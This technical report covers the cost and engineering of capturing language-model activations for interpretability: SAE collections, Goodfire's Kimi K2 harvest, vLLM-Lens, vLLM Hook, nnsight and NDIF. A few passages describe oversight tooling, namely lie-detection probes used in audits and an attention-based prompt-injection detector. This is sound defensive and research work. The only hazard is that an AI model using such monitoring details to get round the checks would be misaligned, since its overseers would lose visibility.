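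The thresholds depend on prices. At the storage company Backblaze's price of $6.95 per TB, three runs are enough for the first two models and two for the others. Interruptible GPUs, which Sarı finds about 46% cheaper for this generation, raise the first two thresholds to ten and eight runs. Google Cloud's fastest storage costs five and a half times as much as its standard storage, so a team that needs the extra reading speed has to reuse its data more often. Recomputing activations from a layer halfway up the model takes only half a pass, so it costs less than the table suggests.

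Storing activations from all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B for a billion tokens would cost about $12,200 a month, while computing them all in a single pass costs $147. If each run trains one SAE and stops the model at the layer it needs, the average run uses half a pass. A month of storage is then cheaper than recomputing only if the team does more than about 170 runs in that month, or nearly three per layer. A team that wants one SAE per layer won't reach that number, but a project like Gemma Scope can, because it trains SAEs with several sparsity settings at every location and also does trial runs.

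DeepMind's claim doesn't hold at these rental prices. The 100 TiB of activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B would cost about $390 to regenerate and $67 a day to store, so storage becomes more expensive within a week. Storage is cheaper for a company that owns its disks. Hard drives for 100 TiB cost about $4,500 at the August 2026 price, or $2.40 a day over five years, excluding servers, power and spare copies. Storing the activations for ten days would then cost a sixteenth as much as regenerating them, which is consistent with the claim, but storing them for 100 days would cost more than half as much. Drives were less than half the price a year earlier, and DeepMind may have run Gemma less efficiently than this calculation assumes, both of which would bring its claim closer to the truth.

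For an outsider, storage would have been a bigger obstacle than compute. At the same GPU price, all the compute behind the first Gemma Scope would cost around $170,000. Renting 20 PiB of storage costs nearly $14,000 a day, so the storage bill would exceed the compute bill in less than two weeks. Storing 110 PB would cost about $2 million a month.

### Training without a store

Recomputing activations takes much less compute per SAE when several SAEs share one pass. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, publishes a library called sparsify that generates activations as the SAEs train, as *Llama Scope* did. Its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, gives the command for training SAEs at every second layer of Llama 3 8B on one node of eight GPUs, using no more than 48 GB of memory on each. Each pass through the model supplies activations to all sixteen SAEs, and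 none are stored on disk.

*Gemma Scope* acknowledges that this approach is better when disks are scarce or slow, or when researchers know all their settings in advance. Parallel runs can share a pass. Storage is worthwhile for runs that have to wait for earlier results, such as when a team looks at its first SAEs and decides to try a different sparsity.

Smaller files make storing activations more attractive again. Yeung's rescaled four-bit format would shrink DeepMind's 100 TiB to 12.5 TiB and cut the storage cost from $67 a day to about $8, if the resulting SAEs were equally good. Replaying a smaller set many times, as Koriagin and colleagues did, helps even more, since each replay reuses the stored activations. Their 153 GiB set would cost about $3 a month to keep.

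### What publication made possible

A DeepMind SAE with 131,072 features takes up less than 4 GB, although DeepMind trained it on 100 TiB of activations. Anyone with a GPU that can run Gemma 2 9B can download the SAE and see which features a prompt activates. People without a GPU can use Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, where Google DeepMind's demo lets them browse labelled features of Gemma 3 27B. The site also has tools for steering and tracing circuits.

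Anthropic's open-source circuit-tracing library, circuit-tracer, traces circuits using transcoders that someone has already trained for the model. Gemma Scope included a set for Gemma 2 2B, which Anthropic used along with Llama-3.2-1B to introduce the library. Gemma Scope 2 added transcoders for every size of Gemma 3, although tracing a circuit takes much more compute on the larger models.

The largest collection of SAEs released outside Google is probably *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models. It covers every layer of seven models, including two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 35 billion parameters. Almost all of its SAEs have a negligible number of dead features, unlike Anthropic's largest SAE, which had over 250 times as many features as the widest in *Qwen-Scope*. The Qwen team also used the features to address faults in its own models. When a model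 mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the team found a strongly active feature for Chinese and suppressed it, and the model then answered only in English.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a set for the chat versions of three smaller Qwen3 models and compares the collections:

| Collection | Models | Places in each layer | Training text |
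|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Google's own |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Google's own |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | Qwen's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3 chat models | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |

People who use the Google or Qwen collections can't fully reproduce them, because the training text is private. They also inherit choices they can't check. For example, the Qwen team excluded extremely large activations to keep training stable, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the team didn't specify the threshold. Finished SAEs are also of limited use to researchers trying to invent a better kind, who still need activations to train on. DeepMind released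 Mishax, the internal tool it used to access Gemma's activations, and the project's Hugging Face page links to it next to the weights, but users still need to supply their own disks and GPUs.

### Whether research followed the tools

DeepMind said at the first launch that it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. Some later work did study models that already had released tools. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines how a few very large activations interfere with SAEs, and part of its evidence comes from 44 released SAEs for Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 models and six more from Qwen-Scope. Testing that many SAEs would be a large project for a team that had to train them all first. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) draws on Gemma Scope 2.

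Other researchers trained their own SAEs when no published set suited them. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used sparsify, with its default settings, to make SAEs for two small Qwen3 models some months before Qwen-Scope came out. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes SAEs for the chat versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a mixture of chats, ordinary text and a few examples of misaligned behaviour. Each SAE has 131,072 features and was trained on one GPU with 500 million tokens. At the prices above, the computation for one such SAE costs about $30. Even if the actual cost was several times higher, almost any research group could afford to train one SAE for a model of this size.

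Published tools probably attracted research, but a few papers can't show how strongly. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models were already popular, which gave developers good reason to build tools for them. Separating the two effects would require counting the papers on each model before and after each set of tools was released. The evidence on model size is clearer. In these examples, the researchers who trained their own SAEs worked on models of eight billion parameters or fewer, and none of the published collections covers a model larger than 35 billion.

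## Harvesting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Researchers have trained individual sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on much larger models than any in the published collections. Goodfire released two SAEs for R1, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, alongside *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. In February 2026, Goodfire described how it had since saved activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

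Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services. According to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Latent Space's interview with two Goodfire staff, the company had just raised $150 million, and the Japanese online retailer Rakuten was using its software to detect personal information in user queries. Goodfire's post about Kimi, *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, is partly promotional and ends with a job advertisement. However, readers can check its main figures by arithmetic, and another team has published costs for similar work on a closely related model.

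NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) gives the model's dimensions as 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Each token uses 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, so only 32 billion parameters are active at a time. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half as much text as English Wikipedia. Its example of a naive setup processes 100 tokens per second and would take 347 days. Goodfire therefore used the inference server SGLang, which is far faster but rearranges the work in ways that interfere with hooks.

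### What an inference server does to activations

Continuous batching keeps the GPUs busy by letting requests join and leave between passes through the model. The server puts the tokens from all current requests end to end in one list. If prompts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens arrive together, a hook receives 12 activations with nothing to mark the boundaries between prompts. The attention code still keeps the prompts apart, but a researcher who treats the 12 activations as one text will match some of them to the wrong context.

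Chunked prefill splits long prompts so that they don't use too much memory or delay other requests. With chunks of 8,192 tokens, a document of 20,000 tokens takes three passes. The hundredth token in the last chunk is token 16,484 of the document, but a hook can't compute that position from the activations alone.

Goodfire also split Kimi over eight GPUs by tensor parallelism, which brings the familiar problem of partial or duplicated activations.

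CUDA graphs cause a different problem. Normally the CPU launches each operation on the GPU separately. A CUDA graph records a series of launches once, and the GPU then replays them without the CPU launching each one again. A PyTorch hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so it runs during the recording but not during the replays. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that the recording also fixes the size of every array and its address in memory. This makes it hard to save activations for some requests and not others.

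Researchers who study attention face a further difficulty because servers compute it with FlashAttention, which saves time by discarding the attention scores (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) instead of writing them to the GPU's main memory. Blum and colleagues had to write a modified version that exports the scores above a chosen threshold. Goodfire avoided this problem because it needed only the residual stream.

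### Goodfire's changes to SGLang

Goodfire needed only prefill, because it prepared all the text, including the model's own answers, before the harvest. This made CUDA graphs less important, and Goodfire left them out. SGLang's *Piecewise CUDA Graph* explains that ordinary CUDA graphs work well for decode, where the batch size is fixed, but not for prefill, where the number of tokens changes from pass to pass.

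The engineers copied Kimi K2 Thinking's residual stream just after each MLP added its output. The GPUs had already combined their results by then, so the engineers didn't need to write code to put slices back together.

The harder part was getting the activations off the GPUs without making the model wait. Goodfire divided this into three steps:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer, a reserved area of its own memory, and carries on with the model. The server adds a short record to a queue, saying where the copy is and which requests it came from, with a signal for when the copy is complete.
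2. A separate thread on the CPU waits for the signal and moves the activations into pinned memory. This is main memory that the operating system keeps in place, which allows faster transfers from the GPU.
3. Another CPU thread separates the batch into its original texts, works out each token's position, compresses the activations and writes them to disk.

The buffers absorb short differences in speed between the model and the disks. If the disks stay slower for long, the buffers fill up, and the server must either pause the model or lose data. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) describes a similar system, DMI-Lib, that lets the user choose whether to pause or lose data.

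Matching activations back to their tokens took particular care because some of SGLang's internal fields, including one for sequence lengths, have different meanings in prefill and decode. A mistake could easily go unnoticed. The SAE would train normally, because its only input is the activations, but researchers would then name its features from the wrong texts.

Goodfire did not report how much the copying slowed the model. DMI-Lib offers a rough guide, since it also uses a staging buffer on the GPU and exports data in the background. Yu and colleagues found that DMI-Lib caused a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% when processing texts in bulk. They also kept CUDA graphs working by writing the copying step as a GPU operation that the graph can record.

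Leaving out CUDA graphs may slow inference more now than it did in February. According to LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026), SGLang now uses a more flexible kind of graph for prefill by default, which makes prefill 1.70 times as fast as it is without graphs. The gain could be much smaller for a model as large as Kimi, because each operation keeps the GPUs busy for longer and the time spent on launches matters less.

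### The cost of one layer

At two bytes per number, the activations take up

3,000,000,000 × 7,168 × 2 = 43 TB

Goodfire reports that compression reduced the data by 23%, to about 33 TB. The uncompressed size was therefore about 43 TB, which is consistent with saving each activation once, since eight copies would have taken 344 TB.

The server processed 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs while saving activations. At that rate, three billion tokens take 59.5 hours on one node or about six hours on ten, which matches Goodfire's figure. The 476 GPU-hours would cost about $1,870 on H100s or $2,200 on H200s at the median rental prices for November 2026 in Sarı's index. Depending on the provider, the H200 cost could range from $1,000 to $6,600.

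Goodfire's post doesn't name the GPU. Mark Bissell, one of its engineers, told Latent Space that he thought Kimi ran on eight H100s, but this would be a tight fit. PyTorch's *TorchSpec* puts the weights of Kimi K2.5, a later model of the same size, at about 575 GB. Split across eight GPUs, they leave 8 GB free on each H100 or 69 GB on each H200. *TorchSpec* recommends at least eight H200s or sixteen H100s, so the H200 price is probably safer to use.

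Goodfire's speed can also be checked against TorchSpec, software for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens at a time and the large model checks them together. The draft model learns from the large model's activations, so training it requires a harvest much like Goodfire's. TorchSpec processed 6 billion tokens with Kimi K2.5 in 1,500 H200-hours, or 4 million tokens per GPU-hour, while Goodfire processed 6.3 million per GPU-hour. TorchSpec's hours include training the draft model, which uses half the GPUs in the recommended setup, so the two results are broadly consistent.

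Both are well below the GPUs' theoretical limit. A pass through Kimi takes about 64 billion operations per token, twice the number of active parameters. At the 40% of an H100's peak speed assumed above for dense models, 3 billion tokens would cost only about $520. Kimi's experts and the traffic between GPUs probably account for much of the gap, so cost estimates based on active parameters alone can be several times too low for mixture-of-experts models.

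The software still saved a lot of money. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same ten nodes would have taken close to a week. That is about 13,400 GPU-hours, or $62,000 on H200s. A well-funded company could have paid this for a single harvest, but few academic groups could, and nobody could repeat it often. With the software, the GPU bill is less than most engineers earn in a month. The cost of writing the software is harder to judge because Goodfire doesn't say how long it took.

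Training an SAE on these activations costs even less. An SAE with 65,536 features would have about 940 million parameters, and one pass through the 3 billion activations would take roughly 12 hours on one H100 and cost about $46, if the disks could supply the data fast enough.

### All 61 layers

Saving every layer takes no more passes through Kimi than saving one, but requires much more storage and faster disks. The table uses the H200 price, Goodfire's compression ratio and a storage price of $0.02 per GiB per month, as in the Gemma Scope calculations.

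| | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed size | 43 TB | 2.6 PB |
| Compressed size | 33 TB | 2.0 PB |
| Data written per second on each node | 154 MB | 9.4 GB |
| GPU rental, if the disks keep up | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| One month's storage | $615 | $37,500 |

A single hard drive can roughly keep up with the activations from one layer. Saving all 61 layers would require ten nodes to write a combined 94 GB per second. If each node could write only 1 GB per second, the harvest would take 56 hours instead of six, and the GPU bill would rise to about $20,600, mostly for idle GPUs.

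Even so, storing activations compares better with recomputing them here than it did for smaller models. A team that trained one SAE per run, and stopped each pass at the layer it needed, would spend about $1,100 per run recomputing activations. Saving all the layers for a month becomes cheaper after 37 runs, which is fewer than one per layer. For Qwen3.5-27B, the same calculation gave about 170 runs. The number is lower for Kimi because a pass is much more expensive but produces only 40% more data per layer.

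Another way to avoid storage costs is to send activations straight to the training GPUs, as PyTorch's TorchSpec does. Its draft models need activations from four layers, so saving them for 6 billion tokens would have taken about 344 TB of storage.

### What the SAE and the steering showed

Goodfire trained an SAE on the saved activations and used its features to steer Kimi while it reasoned about code. In a live demonstration during the Latent Space interview, Bissell asked Kimi to look for a bug in SGLang and, while it was working, amplified feature 43205, which Goodfire had linked to Gen Z slang. Kimi soon began to use slang in its reasoning and replies, but it could still call tools. Bissell also mentioned features for conciseness and for the choice of programming language. He described the demonstration as "pretty hacky" and fragile.

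The demonstration shows that an SAE feature can causally affect a trillion-parameter model during a practical task, but not that using the feature works better than a prompt asking for slang. Goodfire argues that prompts change a model's output but generally not its reasoning, but it didn't compare the two. It also didn't measure whether Kimi became worse at finding bugs while using slang, or how often features had the intended effect.

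The SAE's quality is also unclear. The post doesn't report its reconstruction error, how many of its features are dead, or how much worse Kimi's predictions get when reconstructions replace the activations. In the GPT-4 experiment, this replacement made predictions much worse even with 16 million features. Goodfire's SAE probably has at least 43,000, judging by the slang feature's number. If it isn't much bigger than that, it is hundreds of times smaller than Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet, and it probably misses most of the concepts Kimi uses.

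Some practical tasks may not need an SAE. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, told Latent Space that probes trained directly on activations had often outperformed probes trained on SAE features at detecting things like hallucinations and harmful intent. The work for Rakuten was an exception, which she attributed to noisy training data. Steering through the company's first public interface had also worked less well than prompting and fine-tuning. A probe needs far less data than an SAE. A training set for Kimi with one activation from each of 10,000 labelled examples would take up 143 MB, and even very slow software could collect it.

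### Extraction for faster serving

Goodfire's post described its design but included no code. Inference server developers have since made much of this work unnecessary, mainly because they wanted activations for speculative decoding. LMSYS's *SpecForge v0.3.0* (August 2026) introduced open-source software in which modified SGLang servers capture activations and send them to separate training machines.

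vLLM has had extraction built in since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that developers previously had to modify the server heavily and keep revising their changes as its internals moved on. They often had to turn off useful features as well, including prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when prompts share an opening.

The new design uses vLLM's existing ability to pass activations to a draft model. Its developers added a dummy draft model that makes no predictions and only stores the activations it receives in its own key-value cache. Another component saves them to disk. Since vLLM already tracks which token each cache entry belongs to, the developers didn't need to build a separate record like Goodfire's.

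vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* tells users to turn off chunked prefill, which makes long documents harder to process. The feature only reads activations, so changing them for individual requests requires other software, such as vLLM-Lens. Schmitt-Ulms describes it as working across several GPUs on a single node, which is enough for Kimi K2 Thinking on H200s.

Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 is too large to fit in the memory of eight H200s. Hugging Face lists it with 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.4 TB, and the eight GPUs have only 1.13 TB in total. Harvesting activations from K3 on H200s would need software that can collect them from a model spread over more than one machine. The activations from one layer would take up no more space than K2 Thinking's, because both models have a width of 7,168.

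## vLLM-Lens and other tools for models spread over many GPUs

vLLM's built-in extraction only reads activations, and the user has to choose the layers when starting the server, as the commands in vLLM's *extract hidden states* show. That is enough for collecting a large, uniform dataset. People who test models for dangerous behaviour need more flexibility. They question a model, run a probe on the answer, add a steering vector and ask again, often in many conversations at once. A common workaround was to generate the conversations in vLLM and then load the model again in Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models in PyTorch, to get at the activations.

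In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, released vLLM-Lens, a free plugin that does both jobs on one copy of the model. According to the announcement, *vLLM-Lens* (2026), other tools couldn't run the largest open models, couldn't spread them over several machines, or were far too slow. Some of the behaviour the developers wanted to study had appeared only in models that large.

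### How vLLM-Lens handles a request

The user adds fields to an ordinary vLLM request, such as a list of layers to read or a steering vector to apply. vLLM-Lens picks out these fields, attaches PyTorch hooks to the model if they aren't there yet, and sends any steering vector to the processes that control the GPUs.

vLLM batches the tokens from all current requests but keeps a record of where each request starts, which vLLM-Lens uses to find the right tokens. Suppose requests of 5, 3 and 4 tokens arrive together and only the second asks for steering. The record gives the boundaries as 0, 5, 8 and 12, so the hook adds the vector to rows 5, 6 and 7 and leaves the rest alone. The first request could ask for activations from layer 20 in the same pass, and the third for nothing at all. An auditor can therefore run steered, probed and untouched conversations side by side.

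Under tensor parallelism, every GPU in the group has a full copy of the residual stream, so vLLM-Lens reads it from the first GPU only. It has to add a steering vector on every GPU, however, because each one computes its share of the next layer from its own copy. If only one GPU in a group of four added the steering vector, three quarters of the next layer's attention heads would use the unsteered activation, and the four copies would no longer match.

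vLLM-Lens moves the activations it reads to main memory and compresses them without loss. When the answer is complete, it collects them from the relevant processes and attaches them to the response. It also trims a few surplus activations, because vLLM often computes slightly more tokens than the answer needs.

Returning activations with each response suits an audit, since a 1,000-token conversation produces about 14 MB for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. This method would be a poor way to collect training data for a sparse autoencoder, because all of Goodfire's 43 TB would have to pass through the program that sent the requests.

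Activation oracles, which answer questions about what a model was processing, can share a server with the model they explain. The *vLLM-lens* documentation, written by the plugin's developer, Cooney, includes an example in which the oracle is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server adds to the base model on request. One request reads an activation from the model. A second switches on the adapter, inserts the activation at a placeholder token, and includes a question about it in plain English. The server needs to keep only one copy of the base model in memory. The plugin also works with Inspect, the Institute's software for running evaluations, so a lie-detection probe can score answers like any other automatic grader.

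### Speed on one GPU and on several machines

For the single-GPU benchmark, the developers used OPT-30B, an older 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, to generate 1,000 answers to prompts from Alpaca, an instruction dataset. Each tool had to save the residual stream at one layer for every token. The developers used default settings. For tools without automatic batching, they started with batches of 512 prompts and halved the size until the run fitted in memory.

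| Software | Time relative to vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| vLLM alone, saving nothing | about 0.8 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
| Hugging Face Transformers with hooks | 8.1 |
| nnsight 0.6.3, running on vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

A job that took ten minutes with vLLM-Lens would take about seven and a half hours with TransformerLens. Most of the advantage over Transformers comes from vLLM itself, which was about ten times as fast as Transformers on this task without the plugin's overhead. The model's size probably widened the gap, because its weights alone fill 60 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a tool that wastes memory can process only a few prompts at a time. nnsight, a library for reading and editing model internals, also ran on vLLM but was slower than plain Transformers, so its way of accessing activations at the time added more time than vLLM saved.

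The nnsight team was already working on this. In a provisional test by the vLLM-Lens developers, the coming version of nnsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four. The *nnsight* package had reached version 0.8.4 by late November 2026, so the 10.6-fold difference applies to an older version. The package's documentation lists vLLM support but no speeds, so the provisional test is the better guide to the current gap.

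The developers also warned that running the benchmark on Isambard, the computing cluster on which they had tuned vLLM-Lens, may have favoured the tool. But every request in the benchmark was for the same thing, and they expect a larger advantage in real audits, where steering, probing and ordinary questioning can share a batch.

For larger models, they ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-play samples, using machines with four H100s each.

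| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 |

The Kimi run used about 1.2 GPU-hours, which would cost around $5 at the H100 price in the Gemma Scope calculations. Once someone has trained the probes and loaded the model, an evaluation like this is cheap enough to repeat after every change. The table includes no competing tool because nnsight on vLLM ran out of memory on multi-node setups, even with small models and little more than 100 samples. The table also reports only time, not how well the probes detect lies.

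### What other tools can reach

TransformerLens and nnsight let researchers intervene in many more places. TransformerLens supports methods such as activation patching on a model's internal components, but *eDIF* (2025) notes that users must host the model themselves, which becomes a serious barrier at frontier scale.

In nnsight, a researcher writes ordinary Python as if every internal value were already available. A few lines can set one layer's output to zero and read the effect six layers later, or take a gradient with respect to an activation. The researcher can also run the model's parts out of order. For example, the logit lens applies the final unembedding step to a middle layer's activation to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman et al.) describes an "intervention graph" that separates the experiment from the software running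 the model, so the same code can run on a laptop or a remote service. The vLLM-Lens developers found this graph hard to debug. nnsight's current documentation describes running the user's code in step with the model and giving it the real values, which may be easier to follow.

IBM's vLLM Hook is aimed more at companies that want to monitor or adjust a model they already serve. The user first chooses the relevant layers or attention heads in ordinary research software (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). A configuration file then specifies what vLLM Hook should save or change. The tool can steer the model, save its hidden states (activations between layers), or save the queries and keys used to compute attention.

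Fast servers discard attention scores, but vLLM Hook can recompute them from saved queries and keys. One example uses this to look for prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text the model reads. For IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, the configuration lists 41 attention heads and saves only the last token's query. vLLM Hook then recomputes how strongly those heads attend to the original instructions. A low score suggests that other text in the prompt has drawn attention away from them.

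The system in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) is instead built on DeepSpeed, a library for running models over many GPUs. It ran Llama-3.1 70B on four workstation GPUs with 48 GB each, hardware within reach of many university groups. As the model generates text, the system saves the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer for each new token. It applies the logit lens only after the answer is finished.

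Waiting saves memory. For 1,500 tokens and 80 layers, one set of activations takes

1,500 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.97 GB

or 5.9 GB for all three. A score for each of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary would take about 31 GB per set. After converting the activations, the system keeps only the few most likely tokens at each layer.

Desai and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 41 times over an earlier logit-lens tool, from 0.6 to 25 tokens per second on Llama-3.1 8B. The earlier tool ran the model again for every layer, so much of the gain comes from removing repeated work and is little evidence of how well the new tool splits models over GPUs. The paper places the baseline on one GPU in the text but four in the table, and the caption to its summary of speeds still includes a note to replace dummy values with measured results. It also reports steering at layers 35 and 62 of Llama-3.1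 8B, which has only 32 layers. The design makes sense, but the benchmarks and steering results need checking before anyone relies on them.

Before inference servers became the usual starting point, *FlexModel* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2023) addressed the same problem with a wrapper for PyTorch models that other libraries had already split over GPUs. The user named a part of the model and supplied a function to run there. FlexModel gathered the slices of the activation and passed the full activation to the function, so the user could write code as if the model were on one GPU. The team used it to find induction heads, which help a model continue repeated patterns, in Llama-2-70B on four A100s.

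This convenience could slow the model considerably. Choi and colleagues put hooks on all 32 layers of a simulated network split over four GPUs. A normal pass took 0.12 seconds. Gathering the slices raised this to 0.40 seconds, and copying the activations to main memory as well raised it to 6.07. Pinned memory, which Goodfire later used too, brought the time down to 2.63 seconds, still 21 times slower than a normal pass. vLLM-Lens loses much less speed, partly because it has no slices to gather and, in its benchmark, copied only the residual stream at one layer.

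| Tool | Runs the model in | Can read | Can change | Gradients | Ways to split the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | PyTorch | Most internal values | Most internal values | Yes | Limited support |
| nnsight | PyTorch, Transformers or vLLM | Most internal values | Most internal values | Yes, outside vLLM | On vLLM, tensor (April 2026) |
| vLLM-Lens | vLLM | Residual stream | Residual stream | No | Tensor, pipeline, expert, data |
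| vLLM Hook v1 | vLLM | Hidden states, queries and keys | Hidden states | No | Tensor |
| DeepSpeed-based system | DeepSpeed | Attention, MLP and layer outputs | Attention output | No | Tensor |
| FlexModel | PyTorch, split by other libraries | Output of any named part | Output of any named part | Yes | Tensor, pipeline, data |

### Hooks during sharded training

Training software, which researchers often need for gradients, splits models differently. Under Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), a PyTorch system, each GPU stores a fraction of every layer's weights and processes its own set of texts. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs exchange their fractions so that each has the complete layer, and afterwards each discards the weights it received from the others.

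Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, used FSDP to train lenses on Llama-3.3 70B with 96 A100s. These lenses refine the logit lens by learning a small correction to each activation, so that unembedding it better predicts the model's final output. The team trained 482 lenses, with six for every layer and two more at the ends of the model. Training took about 360 machine-hours with four GPUs per machine, or 1,440 GPU-hours.

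FSDP puts wrappers around the model, so a hook that looks for a layer under its usual name may not find it. The team's code removes the wrappers one by one to reach the original model. It also gathers any activations that arrive in pieces before passing them to a lens.

Activation checkpointing causes a less obvious error by making hooks run twice. To save memory, the software discards most activations after the forward pass, then reruns the affected layers, along with any hooks attached to them, when the backward pass needs those activations. Each GPU in the 70B run processed 2,048 tokens at a time, so a hook that counted tokens would report 4,096. A hook that saved activations would save them twice. If only some layers used checkpointing, only their totals would double, and comparisons between them and the other layers would be wrong.

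Pettyjohn and colleagues fixed this with a flag that the training code switches on during the second computation. The hook does nothing when the flag is on. This works for hooks that only read, but a steering hook has to make the same change both times, or the backward pass would calculate gradients for a different model from the one that produced the output.

The team also trained lenses on Llama-3.1 405B, but only for eight steps. This was enough to show that the code runs on a model of that size, but not that the lenses would work well.

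### Why vLLM's maintainers kept hooks out

vLLM Hook lets researchers choose between speed and flexibility. By default, it reserves space for each selected layer and builds the copying or steering into the CUDA graph, which saves time by fixing in advance what the GPUs will do. Researchers who want to run their own code at a chosen point can use ordinary PyTorch hooks instead, but they have to turn CUDA graphs off. Even with the faster method, Ko and colleagues advise users to select as few internal values as possible.

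To keep vLLM-Lens fast and simple, its developers limited it to the residual stream. That is enough for many probes and steering vectors, but some findings require access to other parts of the model. Pettyjohn and colleagues used their lenses to look for signs of toxic language in six places in each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then tried to reduce the toxicity by changing the activations there. The MLP outputs showed the weakest signs of toxicity, yet changing them reduced it most. A comparison of six places can't establish a general rule, but a researcher with access only to the residual stream would not have noticed this difference.

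vLLM's maintainers long left this kind of access to plugins. They were concerned about speed, about added complexity, and about stability on servers that many customers share. The last of these matters less in a research lab. On a commercial server, a hook that fills the GPU's memory for one customer's experiment can slow down or crash everyone else's requests.

The project did accept Schmitt-Ulms's built-in extraction, *Add hidden states extraction system* (2026), on 2 March, a month after he proposed it. It reuses the speculative-decoding path, so it added less new machinery than a general hook system would have.

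vLLM's built-in extraction still slows the server considerably. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports that it reduced prefill speed by about 41% on Qwen3-4B with batches of 16 or more prompts. DMI, the group's own software, reduced it by less than 3% and captured about 13 times as much data per token. The group had an interest in the result and tested one small model, on which each pass is quick and copying takes up a larger share of the time. IBM's *vLLM.hook* notes that built-in extraction also has to load a draft model, which leaves less memory for the key-value cache and therefore for other requests. IBM found that vLLM Hook produced equivalent activations without this overhead.

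Plugins avoid these problems for everyone who doesn't use them, but their developers have to keep up with vLLM's frequent changes. When the Institute released vLLM-Lens, nnsight's version for vLLM worked with only one vLLM release. AI coding agents may make keeping up easier. The Institute's developers found that agents could add new hooks to vLLM-Lens fairly easily but had trouble understanding vLLM's own internals.

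*Introducing interp-engine* (Lin, August 2026) presents a newer tool, which now runs Neuronpedia and offers more access at close to full speed. The tool uses vLLM by default and can read and change activations at 34 standard points, which have the same names in every model. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, it processed over 40 times as many tokens per second as Transformers. Lin also compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other tools, which he helped to fix. Speed benchmarks like the Institute's would not have revealed these errors.

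## The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service for researchers

vLLM-Lens and its competitors are free, but their users have to find the GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University in Boston, removes that requirement for some researchers. It runs large open-weight models on a US supercomputer and lets people elsewhere read and change the activations over the internet. Users write their experiments with *nnsight* and send them to NDIF by adding a key and the setting "remote=True".

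### A patch from one prompt to another

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example of activation patching on Llama-3.1 8B. The model normally completes the prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". They run a second prompt with "Colosseum" in place of "Louvre", take the activation after the sixth layer at the last token of "Colosseum", and write it over the activation after the same layer at the last token of "Louvre". The model then completes the first prompt with "Rome".

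On NDIF, the experiment goes like this:

1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no weights. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that name the layer, the two tokens and the values to return.
2. nnsight sends these instructions and the prompts to NDIF, which adds the request to a queue for that model.
3. When the request's turn comes, the server runs both prompts through the model. At the sixth layer it copies the activation across, and the model carries on from there.
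4. The server stores the values that the researcher asked for, and the researcher's computer downloads them.

The 8 KiB copied activation stays on the server. A researcher who wants only the most likely next token gets back a single number. Returning the scores for all 128,256 vocabulary tokens at every position of a 12-token prompt would take about 3 MB.

If the model is split across several GPUs, each GPU receives the full instructions. NDIF joins the slices of an activation before the researcher's operation runs and splits the result again afterwards, so the same code works on a model of any size.

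The published example also contains a mistake that produces no error message. Its PyTorch version pads the shorter prompt on the left, so both prompts end at the same position. The words after "Louvre" and "Colosseum" are identical, so the last tokens of the two names must also line up. But the code uses positions 5 and 6 for them, so at least one position is wrong.

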